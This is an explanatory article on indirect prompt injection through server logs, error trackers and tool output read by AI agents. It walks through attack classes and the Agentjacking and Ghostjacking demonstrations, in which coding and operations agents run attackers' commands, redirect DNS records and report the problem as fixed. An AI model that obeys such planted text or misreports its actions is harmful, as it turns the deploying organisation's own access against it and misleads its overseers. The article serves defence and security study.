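# Prompt injection through logs and tool output

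## How language models come to read logs and tool output

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model. Someone with no authority over the model plants text where the model will read it, and the text changes what the model does or concludes. The text can be in a web page or an email. It can also be in a server log, an error report or the result of a database query, because strangers supply part of these records and companies now have models read them to spot intrusions, trace bugs and repair outages.

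### The context window and its roles

A language model takes in text and continues it. It processes text as tokens, short pieces that may be a whole common word or a fragment of a rare one. Before it answers, it reads a single sequence of tokens, called the context window. This sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far and any attached documents, and the model has no separate input for material that it should read but not obey.

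To keep the parts distinguishable, the application labels each stretch of text with a role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), a study of how models represent who is speaking, uses five roles: system, user, the model's own reasoning, assistant and tool. The system role holds the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as "sort these alerts by urgency". The user role holds requests, the assistant role holds the model's visible replies, and the tool role holds whatever a program returns to the model. The labels are part of the sequence. A chat template, the fixed format for a given model, surrounds each stretch with special tokens, which are vocabulary items that mark where a role's text begins and ends. Developers often add other boundaries inside a stretch, such as tags, brackets or headings. The term "section marker" covers both special tokens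 and these added boundaries.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), an early edition of the company's document on how its models should behave, says that the application, not the model, sets each message's role label. The label is therefore as trustworthy as the software around the model, but the content under it may not be. The same edition assigns the user role to what end users type and also uses it as "a catch-all" for other data the model is meant to see. A user's question and a stranger's document could therefore carry the same label.

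Developers train models to give different weight to text from different roles. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes instructions as coming from OpenAI, developers and users. Each instruction has an authority level, and the higher level should prevail in a conflict. Training only makes a model tend to follow this ranking, so text anywhere in the context window can still affect the answer. Tool output is meant to affect the answer, since a search result that could not do so would be useless.

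### Tools, agents and the Model Context Protocol

Without tools, a model can only suggest steps for someone else to carry out. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes the user as becoming the model's hands, while the model infers whatever it cannot see. Tool calls let the model act without relying on the user to carry out each step. The application describes the available tools in the context window, and the model writes a structured request instead of an answer. The application then runs the named program and puts the result, called the tool output, into the window under the tool role. A model that can act by calling tools, as well as answer, is an agent. Most agents repeat this loop many times, choosing each call based on the last result.

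Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common format for connecting models to outside systems. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three kinds of program: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the model, such as a coding assistant. It runs several clients, each of which talks to one server, and each server wraps a data source such as a file system, a database or a remote service. Servers cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers. But the host gathers context from all its clients, so text from a guarded database and text from a public bug tracker can end up a few lines apart in the model's context window.

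The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) illustrates a tool call with a weather lookup. The request names the tool and passes it "New York", and the result is a small object containing a few lines of plain text with the temperature and conditions. Servers may also return structured data that a program can check against a schema, but under the specification, they should send the same data as text too. Tool execution errors are returned the same way, and clients should pass them to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. Error messages often repeat the input that caused them.

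The specification calls tools "model-controlled" because the model can decide when to use them. It recommends a human in the loop who can refuse a call, but that person must approve a query before seeing the text it will return.

In its July 2026 release announcement, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Downloads include automated builds, so they are a poor count of users. Honeycomb, whose product lets engineers query telemetry, gave a more telling figure in the same announcement when it said that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

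### Logs and other telemetry

Telemetry is what a running system records about itself. In their survey of 183 papers on language models in IT operations, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) sort it into three main types. Metrics are measurements such as memory use or network delay. Traces follow one request through the services that handle it. Logs are detailed records of events, such as error messages, transactions and user activity. Alerts and error reports, which monitoring software assembles from this data, are also telemetry.

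Logs matter for prompt injection mainly because they hold free text. A programmer writes a message with gaps, which the running system fills in. Log parsing reverses this by separating the constant part of each message, called the template, from the variable parts. Zhang and colleagues explain that older parsers often depended on handmade rules or narrow training data and did not transfer well between systems. Language models can read unstructured text without that preparation, which is a large part of their appeal to operators. But this also means that the raw wording of a log entry now reaches the model and can affect its behavior.

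### Three uses in 2026

A security operations centre (SOC) consists of the team and systems that monitor an organisation's alerts and logs for intrusions. A SOC receives many alerts, most of them harmless, so it may have a language model assistant review them first. When an alert arrives, the assistant fetches the log entries around it, checks whether the same account or address has appeared before, and writes a short verdict. Depending on its permissions, it then passes the case to an analyst or closes it.

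When a program crashes in production, monitoring software files an error report with the error message, the location in the code and often some of the input. A coding agent then reads the report, looks for the fault in the source code, and proposes or makes a change. The Model Context Protocol announcement lists Sentry, which sells error monitoring, among the companies that can adopt the new version from its first day.

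An operations agent tries to keep a service running. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which a service becomes too slow after a routine deployment. The agent retrieves the recent changes, runs a few well-chosen queries on logs, metrics and traces, and proposes a remedy, such as switching off a new feature. The proposal should go through policy checks and a trial on a small part of the traffic before anything changes. The paper defines an agent's level of autonomy by the tools it can read with, the tools it can write with, and the checks it cannot bypass.

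Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, audited 22 operations systems based on what they did in evaluations rather than their stated aims. Fourteen were copilots, whose advice a human judges and carries out. Six investigated on their own but had read-only access. Two could make changes, within tight limits. The audit covers only systems with a description published up to August 2026, and commercial products may be able to do more. Still, it suggests that the most common damage from a misled model would be a wrong diagnosis that a person believes.

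In all of these uses, a language model (the "analysing model") reads logs or tool output to classify, summarise, diagnose or act.

### One failed login, from the server to the summary

Suppose that a visitor to a company's website mistypes a password. The web server refuses the login and appends a line to its log:

```
2026-11-30T09:14:07Z WARNING auth: rejected login,
  username="m.lopez", source=203.0.113.24,
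  client="ExampleBrowser/4.1"
```

| Part of the record | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time | The server's clock |
| "WARNING auth: rejected login" | The programmer who wrote the logging code |
| Username | The visitor, who can type anything the form accepts |
| Source address | The visitor's network connection; the visitor has some choice of address but cannot put words there |
| Client | The visitor's browser, which sends its own name; another program could send any other text |

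A collector copies the line to a central store. Some minutes later, a SOC assistant investigating an unrelated alert queries the store for the last hour's rejected logins. The store returns this line with a dozen others, and the application places them all in the context window under the tool role. The model writes: "One rejected login for m.lopez from 203.0.113.24 at 09:14. No further attempts; probably a typing error."

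In this harmless example, the string that the visitor typed into a form passed through four programs and came out unchanged in a summary that an analyst will read. In the context window, the whole line had a single role, and only the quotation marks around the name showed that a stranger had supplied it.

The login form in this example is an output channel, meaning any route through which an outsider can make a system record or return text they choose. Such channels are common because systems record failures together with the input that caused them. When an attacker uses one to influence the analysing model, the injected text is the attacker's words as they appear in the log or tool result.

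### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". The programmer Simon Willison named it "prompt injection" in a September 2022 post. The day before, Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained other instructions. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, attributed the flaw to developers joining their own instructions and the user's text into one string.

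Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database executes part of the input. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in an April 2023 update he wrote that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on their current architecture.

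In these first examples the attacker typed straight into the application, which is direct prompt injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when someone other than the user does the prompting. Bing Chat and Microsoft's Security Copilot had just appeared, and such products drew on material from many sources. An attacker could leave instructions in that material for somebody else's model to read. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instructions come from what the model reads rather than from its user or operator. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated it on Bing Chat and other systems, and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

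They also distinguished passive delivery, where the attacker leaves text on a page and waits for a search to retrieve it, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it, for example by email. A log entry has elements of both, because the attacker sends it in but it stays in storage until a query retrieves it, perhaps weeks later.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, turned the idea into a definition. An application joins an instruction *s* to some data *x* and gives the result to a model *f*, which returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*), where ⊕ means that one string follows the other. In the login example, *s* asks for a summary of the rejected logins and *x* is the log lines. The attacker has a task of their own, with an instruction *s′* and data *x′*, and replaces *x* with an altered version:

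*x̃* = *A*(*x*, *s′*, *x′*)

Here *A* is the attacker's method of combining the pieces. The attack succeeds if the model reads *s* ⊕ *x̃* and carries out the attacker's task instead of the original one. The attacker cannot change *s* or the model, and does not need to know what *s* contains. Someone who can fill in a login form but has never seen the SOC's prompt is in this position.

### Jailbreaking, data poisoning and log forging

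People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which someone persuades a model to do what it was trained to refuse. According to Liu and colleagues, a jailbreaker wants the model to carry out the unsafe task in the prompt, while an injection replaces the task with another, which may be harmless. No model would refuse "Close this alert" on principle, for example. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the two terms. His test for prompt injection, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether trusted and untrusted text have been joined together. However, Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard references, the OWASP Top 10 for language models (2025) and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking under prompt injection. Statistics that follow those lists may therefore mix the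 two.

In training-data poisoning, an attacker slips examples into the data a model learns from, and the effect stays in the model's parameters. Prompt injection doesn't change the parameters and works only while the injected text is in the context window. Writers also use "poisoning" for planting text in documents that a model will later retrieve. This can mislead readers, because the attack is indirect prompt injection.

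Of the related attacks, log forging is the most similar and by far the oldest. *CWE-117*, an entry in the public list of software weaknesses maintained by the non-profit organisation MITRE, has described the underlying weakness since 2006. A program has this weakness if it writes outside input into a log without neutralising characters that have a special function there. In MITRE's example, a web application logs any input that it fails to read as a number. If the input contains a line break, the text after it starts a new line, and the log gains a false entry reporting that a user has logged out. Forged entries can hide an intruder's tracks or throw suspicion on somebody else. If a program processes the log, they can also make the file unreadable or exploit a fault in the program.

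Log forging targets human readers and parsers, so the program counters it by replacing each line break with visible characters, which keeps each event in one entry. *CWE 117*, a page of coding guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), shows a rejected login logged this way. The record is a single line that a parser will treat correctly, but it still contains all of the forger's text, which a language model will read.

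### What injected text pretends to be

Published attacks on models that analyse logs and tool output differ in wording, route and target, but nearly all depend on a pretence. It is useful to distinguish four kinds, because they exploit different tendencies in the model and need different defences.

- **An order.** The text has the form of an instruction, though it sits where only data should be: *[instruction to mark the alert as harmless]*.
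- **A trusted speaker.** The text passes itself off as the words of someone whom the model has reason to heed, such as the user, the developer, a security team or the model itself: *[note in the name of an administrator]*.
- **A section boundary.** The text contains a sign that the log or tool result has ended and something else has begun: *[false end-of-log heading]*. Forged chat-template tokens are the most technical variety.
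- **A fact.** The text gives no instruction and simply reports something untrue that bears on the verdict: *[claim that the login attempts were a planned test]*.

Liu and colleagues had earlier classified attacks by what the attacker puts between the genuine data and the injected instruction. Their five classes only partly match the four pretences.

| Class in Liu and colleagues | What the attacker adds | Pretence |
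|---|---|---|
| Naive attack | Nothing; the instruction follows the data directly | Order |
| Context ignoring | A sentence telling the model to drop its task | Order |
| Escape characters | A special character, such as a line break, to suggest a change of context | Section boundary |
| Fake completion | An invented answer to the original task | Trusted speaker (the model itself) and section boundary |
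| Combined attack | All of the above devices | Order, trusted speaker and section boundary |
| No counterpart | | Fact |

All five classes end in an instruction, and the right-hand column names what the attacker adds to it. The additions made little difference on GPT-4 in 2023. Liu and colleagues scored how well the model performed the injected task, averaged over 49 pairings of original and injected tasks. The bare instruction scored 0.62 out of 1 and fake completion 0.70, with escape characters and context ignoring in between. These scores are close to an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model does what a study counts as the attacker's aim. They differ because a model that obeys but does the injected task badly also loses points. Disguise matters more when a detector, a separate filter or classifier, tries to recognise injected text before or after the model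 reads it.

Whether a false report in a log counts as prompt injection depends on the definition. Liu and colleagues use the term only for attacks that make the model do a different task. They use "adversarial prompts" for attacks that leave the model doing its original task but getting it wrong, which is what a false report does. Their definition therefore excludes false reports, as does any definition that requires an instruction. Willison's definition includes them because it covers any attack that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt. False reports belong with the other attacks here because they enter through the same output channels, and because an analyst who reads "harmless, no action needed" cannot tell whether an injected instruction or a false report produced that verdict.

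Some texts fall into two classes. A forged special token that opens a user's turn is a false section boundary, and it also gives the text after it a false speaker. A note signed in the security team's name, saying that an address belongs to a planned test, combines a false speaker with a false fact. To classify such a text, it helps to remove one pretence and ask whether the rest could still mislead. The note counts as a false fact if its claim would be just as convincing unsigned, and as a false speaker if nobody would believe the claim without the signature. A forged user's turn usually needs both of its pretences to mislead, so it counts under both classes.

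## Why an attacker who can make a system write text can reach the model

In the login example, a visitor with no account put words in front of a SOC assistant by typing them into a form. Whether such a visitor can also change what happens next depends on four premises:

1. Outsiders can cause a system to store text that they chose.
2. That text enters the context window of an analysing model.
3. The model may treat text in its context window as an instruction, whatever the text's source.
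4. A person or a program acts on the model's output.

If all four hold, an outsider can affect what an organisation does without ever logging in. For a single planted text, the chance of harm is a product:

*P*(harm) = *P*(stored) × *P*(read | stored) × *P*(obeyed | read) × *P*(acted on | obeyed)

The vertical bar means "given that". If any factor is zero, so is the product. Published figures tend to cover one factor each. Counts of "exposed" organisations mostly measure whether an outsider can get text stored, while attack success rates mostly measure whether a model obeys text the experimenter has already given it. Neither figure is the chance that a given company will be harmed.

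An attack that plants a false fact contains no instruction to follow, so in that case the third factor is the chance that the model treats the text as true.

### Fields that outsiders can fill

Five fields that outsiders can fill appear in many investigations. One comes from the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses.

| Field | How an outsider can set it | What an analyst learns from it |
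|---|---|---|
| User agent | The visitor's program sends its own name with each request | Which tool made the request; many scanners have recognisable names |
| URL | The visitor can ask for any address on the site, including pages that do not exist | Which page or weakness the visitor was looking for |
| Attempted username | The visitor types it into the login form | Whether someone is guessing names or already has a staff list |
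| DNS query | A computer looks up a domain name that an outsider chose, for instance in a link | Which outside machines the computer tried to contact; some malware hides stolen data in the names it looks up |
| Exception message | A program reports an error and repeats the input that caused it | What failed, and on what input |

These fields differ in how much text they can hold. A DNS name has at most 253 characters and normally no spaces, whereas many servers accept a user agent string as long as a paragraph.

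An operator could delete all five before a model reads the log, but the analyst would then know little more than that something failed, when it failed, and where the request came from. Milder treatments lose part of the same information. If a program replaces each username with a code, an analyst can still count repeated attempts on one account but can't see that the attempted names follow the company's own naming pattern. If a program sorts user agents into known types, it labels all the unfamiliar ones "other", which hides the ones an investigator most wants to read.

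Web server logs are only one place where an attacker can write text. IANS Research's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) quotes Jeff Brown, a member of the firm's faculty, who lists firewall block logs, intrusion alerts, error trackers, mailboxes for reporting abuse and phishing, fraud alerts, support tickets and vendor bulletins. Several of these exist so that strangers can report things. Brown advises treating two commercial systems, Datadog and Sentry, as if anyone could write to them, because the keys needed to do so are so easy to find.

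An assistant that saw only numbers, such as a memory reading of 71%, would be safe from injected instructions, although an outsider could still change the numbers by sending traffic. But metrics usually carry labels, such as the name of a service or the page a visitor requested, and a careless choice of label lets in outside text. Engineers already discourage free text in labels, but they do so because every new value creates another series to store. Metrics also tend to show that something is wrong without showing why. The operations agent in Bilal and colleagues' slow-service example also queries logs and traces, which are full of text.

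### From the record to the context window

A stored record still has to reach the model. In a large company, a log line passes through a collector and a parser to a central store, which security teams call a SIEM (security information and event management). Any of these stages can drop or shorten a field, and most records expire without anyone querying them.

How much a pipeline protects the model depends on what it passes on. Reducing a thousand failed logins to a count removes the attacker's text, but parsing a line only moves the text, intact, into a named field. Truncation limits length, but a short text such as *[instruction to mark the alert as harmless]* fits into most fields. Precautions against log forging also leave the text in place.

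*Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by John Seymour of Salesforce for the DEF CON 34 hacker conference in August 2026, describes a two-step evaluation of this stage. It first catalogues the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM, then tests, field by field, whether injected content reaches the agents built on top of the SIEM and steers them. This design separates whether the text arrives from whether the model obeys it, which most demonstrations don't do. The abstract distinguishes four effects: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, denial of analysis (the agent can't reach any conclusion) and tool calls that the attacker directs. It names no fields and gives no rates, but it divides the effects into realistic and theoretical, which implies that some injections fail on the way.

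Pipeline design can further limit the influence of injected text. Cloudflare (2026), which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, describes AI agents that analyse security alerts for its Managed Defense service. Deterministic code collects the evidence and the models only interpret it, so injected text has less chance to influence which records the system fetches. Injected text in those records can still reach a model unless another step removes it.

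### Agentjacking: a false error report

In the summer of 2026, Tenet Security, an Israeli startup with a commercial interest in the subject, demonstrated two complete attack routes through commercial products. The company announced the attack it calls Agentjacking on 9 June and launched publicly on 17 June. *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) covered the launch.

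Agentjacking starts from a feature of Sentry, the error-monitoring service. When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, the browser has to send Sentry an error report, so it needs a key, called a Data Source Name (DSN), that identifies the customer's project. Anyone who reads the page's code can therefore get the key. Sentry's documentation page *Data Source Name (DSN)* says these keys are safe to publish because they allow people to submit events but not to read any data. It also acknowledges that anyone can use a key to send events with any content, and calls such abuse "a rare occurrence". A separate Sentry help page, *My DSN key is publicly visible is this a security vulnerability*, says it is not.

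That answer made sense while people read the reports. A false one wasted a developer's time, and the customer could replace the key. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes what changes when a coding agent reads them:

1. The attacker uses the public key to send Sentry a false error report. Part of the report has the look of Sentry's own advice on how to resolve an error, and contains *[command to run the attacker's program]*.
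2. Sentry stores the report among the genuine ones.
3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors.
4. The agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, and the report enters the context window as tool output.
5. The agent runs the command on the developer's machine, with the developer's permissions.

The program could then reach cloud keys, access tokens for code repositories and the addresses of private repositories. The report uses two of the four pretences, an order and a trusted speaker, since the supposed advice seems to come from Sentry.

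Tenet counted 2,388 exposed organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* explains that these are organisations with valid keys through which an outsider could inject events. Sentry intends the keys to be public, so the figure measures how widely outsiders can write to error trackers. It doesn't measure how many of these organisations have connected an agent to Sentry, or how many have connected one that is allowed to run commands.

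The 85% success rate applies to the later steps. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, it comes from controlled tests in which Tenet hijacked the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Neither The Next Web nor Infosecurity Magazine reports the number of attempts or a separate rate for each agent, so one unusually weak or strong product could have skewed the average.

The third figure, more than 100 agents, is the hardest to interpret because it is unclear how many of them Tenet set up itself and how many were in use at other companies. Tenet writes that it saw them act on injected errors "in controlled testing", and adds that it confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Infosecurity Magazine describes more than 100 "real-world targets". CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports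 that a single injection took over all the coding agents of a company worth $250 billion, which The Next Web lists only as exposed. A test on Tenet's own agent shows that a model will obey injected text, but a test on another company's agent also shows that the whole attack can work in ordinary use, because nobody arranged for the agent to read the report or chose its permissions for the test. Tenet's mention of confirmed execution at outside organisations suggests that at least some cases were of this second kind. CPO Magazine found it unclear whether any criminals had used the technique.

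Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix it at the root, which it considered "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks one specific string. CPO Magazine reports that Sentry suggested placing a defence in middleware, meaning software between the error tracker and the agent. The filter does little, since an attacker can change the wording. Sentry's refusal to fix the root problem is easier to justify, because it can't tell a real crash from an invented one when both arrive from unknown browsers with the same public key. If it accepted reports only from authenticated senders, it would miss most crashes on public websites. But Sentry controls how its MCP server presents a report to a model, including whether a stranger's text can look like Sentry's advice.

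### Ghostjacking: a blocked request

On 9 August 2026, at DEF CON 34, Tenet presented a second set of attacks, called Ghostjacking. The best known goes through a web application firewall, a filter that inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks.

SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* gives the fullest account. The attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's firewall is bound to block. The firewall logs the blocked request, including its user agent, which contains injected text written to look like a security scanner's finding. Later, an employee asks an agent to review the blocked requests. To resolve the supposed finding, the agent changes the company's DNS records so that the company's website visitors and email go to the attacker's machines. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents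 Bad* reports that the agent then tells the employee it has dealt with the issue.

A stricter firewall would not have helped. According to a Russian news report, *Межсетевой экран заблокировал атаку — а потом сам её и провёл* (Antipov, 2026), the firewall blocked the malicious request every time Tenet tried it. The attack depended on this blocking, because the log of blocked requests carried the attacker's text to the agent. It also depended on the agent's permissions. In the demonstration, one agent could both read firewall events and change DNS settings.

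Tenet says the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code in the configuration that Cloudflare recommends. SC Media identifies the model as Sonnet 4.6. If "nine out of ten" means exactly ten trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 56% to nearly 100%. Even a 56% success rate would be alarming for an attack that needs no password.

The other two attacks had similar effects through different channels. Datadog, a monitoring company, issues keys for the public part of a website, much as Sentry does. Tenet used such a key to plant a false urgent alert, and an agent that an engineer had asked to check for errors ran the attacker's command. In the laboratory, this exposed cloud credentials. The new attack on Sentry went through Seer, Sentry's own AI assistant. Seer read a false report and presented the report's proposed fix as its own finding.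 A coding agent then acted on that finding. According to Antipov, the agent did not receive the original injected text directly. This matters for the second premise because a company that keeps raw error reports away from its coding agent may still pass on their contents in another model's summary.

Reports of how many organisations are at risk conflict, and the larger numbers are the weaker ones.

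| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 48 organisations, 6 of them in the Fortune 500 | Users of a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, according to SC Media |
| More than 2,700 | Exposed Datadog keys, according to SC Media and SecurityWeek; Antipov gives the same number as organisations with signs of a vulnerable configuration |
| More than 15,000 organisations | Tenet's extrapolation from 73 public documents about 48 companies, according to Antipov |
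| "Half of Fortune 500 companies" | The opening claim in Infosecurity Magazine's report, apparently based on how many of them use Cloudflare (42%) or Datadog (48%) |

The claim about half of the Fortune 500 in Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* is weak evidence of exposure, because a company can use Cloudflare without connecting an agent to its firewall log. The 48 organisations are the best estimate of the four, but even their set-ups were only "potentially susceptible".

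Tenet reported its findings to Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare in June. The coverage in SC Media, SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine includes no statement from Cloudflare or Datadog, and SC Media reports the platforms' position only in Tenet's words. According to Tenet, everything fixable was fixed before the talk, and the platforms accept that they can't eliminate the remaining pattern on their side. Anthropic patched a separate flaw that Tenet found in the Claude Desktop application, because it was an ordinary fault in a particular program.

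Tenet profits if companies worry about agents, and it sells something close to the remedy it favours, a control that watches an agent at runtime and stops it before it acts. This is a reason for caution about its rates and estimates of exposure, which nobody else has reproduced in the published coverage. The mechanism is better supported, because Sentry's documentation confirms that strangers can write whatever they like into an error report, and Sentry acknowledged the problem when Tenet reported it.

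### Why the model may obey a log entry

In each of these attacks, the agent treated text from a record as an instruction. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a database attack, and much of the debate about whether this weakness in models can be fixed depends on the comparison between the two.

The standard remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query. To look up a customer's email address by name, a website sends the database two separate things:

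```
command:    SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = ?
parameter:  [whatever the visitor typed]
```

The database parses the command before it takes the visitor's input, so the input cannot change what the command does. The command finds the rows in which the name equals one value, and the database uses the input only as that value. If the visitor typed a database command, the database looks for a customer with that text as a name and finds no match.

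The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) encouraged the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection before warning against it. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the centre had called prompt injection a possible "SQL injection of the future" two years earlier. On 8 December 2025 it published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The text argues that security professionals who rely on the analogy will choose the wrong defences.

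Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and values differently. David C argues that a language model makes no such distinction, since it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Detectors, training that gives priority to real instructions, and marks that label some text as data all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C concludes that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a remedy as complete as the one for SQL injection, and that developers should concentrate on making attacks less likely and less harmful.

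This argument from how models work isn't a proof, because a distinction can be reliable without being built in, and models learn many distinctions from training alone. Computer memory is also a partial counterexample. It stores programs and data as the same kind of bits, but engineers later added hardware protections that stop a processor from running data as code. David C cites memory tagging in Arm processors as a remedy of this general type. Role labels might seem to do the same for tokens.

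A processor can block a piece of data from running as code, because the program only needs to read, copy or compare it. In a parameterised query, the visitor's input can affect the result only by matching a name or failing to match. But when a model diagnoses a fault, any word in the log may properly change the diagnosis, and an error message that recommends a restart may be useful evidence. No fixed rule separates using that message as evidence from obeying it. Training can get a model to make this distinction in most cases, which is a weaker guarantee than a parameterised query gives, and how well models keep track of who is speaking is an empirical question.

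Steelwise's *Prompt injection is not the new SQL injection*, a reply to the NCSC from a consultancy that reviews such systems, accepts all this but objects to the focus on injection itself. Drawing on an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier for Lawfare, it treats injection as the first stage of a longer attack. It advises defenders to assume that this stage will succeed and to disrupt the later ones by limiting what the agent can access, what it may do and what an attacker can leave behind for later attacks. In practice this is close to David C's own advice, which relies mainly on ordinary, non-model safeguards around the system.

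An application can restore the missing separation outside the model by using fixed code to decide which actions are possible and letting the model work only within those limits. David C points to research on such designs by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. The claim that no complete remedy exists therefore applies to the model on its own, and it remains an open question how much of a given task an application can place outside the model's control.

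The comparison with SQL injection holds better historically. By David C's account, the attack was first described in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, when websites everywhere depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after about a decade of breaches. SQL injection lasted that long even though it has a complete technical fix. Prompt injection has no such fix, so it could last longer, and companies are now quickly connecting models to their systems.

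### Do newer models resist?

The most natural objection to the third premise is that it describes old models. Developers train each generation to ignore instructions in tool output. Tenet's Cloudflare result is for Sonnet 4.6, and its rate of nine in ten can't be assumed to hold for other models, including its successors.

Tenet's own work contains signs of resistance. The agents failed to do what the attacker wanted in about 15% of the Agentjacking tests. That contradicts CPO Magazine's statement that an agent would "always" execute the instructions, even after a warning not to trust them. SecurityWeek also reports a controlled experiment, with memory switched off, in which one AI session developed an attack on another. The target refused several times before it accepted a version and carried it out. The model therefore recognised some injected text, but its refusal of one version did not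 mean it would refuse the next.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, agents ran the planted code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. This instruction may have failed because it left the model to decide which data was untrusted, and the false report looked like advice from Sentry, a service the developer had chosen to connect.

Even a large improvement leaves a gap if the attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

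1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 1% and the attacker makes 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. This overstates the attacker's chances because it treats the attempts as independent, when a model that ignores a text once will probably ignore it again, and because many of the 200 records would never reach a model. Repeated attempts would also leave traces. David C expects attackers to need practice, and therefore recommends that operators log and investigate failed tool calls. Still, writing to a public log takes almost no effort, so a defence that works very well against an employee's occasional mistake may be inadequate against an outsider who keeps trying.

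A better model therefore lowers the third factor in the product, perhaps by a lot. The premise is only that a model *may* obey, so refuting it would require a model that never does.

### The agent as a confused deputy

Text in a log does nothing by itself. *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, from the security company Trend Micro, gives the example of text in a database, which would sit in its row forever without an agent. Its illustration shows a customer table before and after an attack in which an agent with access to the database acted on the attacker's text, leaving every email address encrypted under the attacker's key.

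Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident with a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form that a computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system allowed it to write files there. The compiler also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the file that held the company's billing records, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to access that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's rights and let it overwrite the records.

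The compiler was a deputy because it acted for someone else, and it was confused because it used its own authority for a request that came from the user. In Ghostjacking, the attacker had no right to change the company's DNS records, but the agent did because an employee had given it access. When the agent asked for the change, Cloudflare's systems received a permitted request from a permitted client. An attacker therefore needs no permissions in the victim's system, and ordinary security tools miss the attack. The Next Web reports that Agentjacking passed endpoint protection, firewalls and access management because no step in it was unauthorised.

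Hardy's remedy was to tie authority to the request. The user would give the compiler the output file's name and the user's own permission to write to it. The compiler would use only that permission, so an attempt to write to the billing file would fail. For this to work, the deputy must know who made each request. A compiler can know this because it receives the user's file name and its own through separate routes. But when a model writes a tool request, nothing in the request reliably shows which passage of the context window led to it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a model they can only limit the damage, which at worst equals whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

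David C credits an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista with a rule that applies Hardy's idea to models: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Anyone on the internet can write to a firewall's log of blocked requests, so under this rule an agent that reads the log should have only the privileges of an anonymous visitor, which do not include changing DNS records. The agent could still explain what happened, but it could not make repairs, which are the reason many companies buy operations agents.

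### Can a person check the record?

Many models that analyse logs and tool output can only advise people. Of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 worked this way, and the agents in Cloudflare's Managed Defense also send their recommendations to human analysts. An analyst who doubts a recommendation can open the raw log entry, where the injected text is usually visible. A scanner's finding in a user agent field, for example, would look strange to anyone who knows what the field normally contains.

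Tenet recommends that a person approve every command before an agent runs it. This safeguard works only if the person checks the record the agent read and considers who could have written each part of it. Someone who reads only the agent's explanation will see a plausible fix for a plausible error. When Seer is in the chain, the agent's source appears to be an analysis by Sentry, and the person has to look one step further back to find the stranger's report.

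Checking every underlying record would also take up the time the model was meant to save, so analysts tend to open the records behind verdicts that look serious or odd. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed aims for a verdict of "harmless", and if the assistant may close such alerts itself, a person may never see the record.

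## Commands written into logs and tool results

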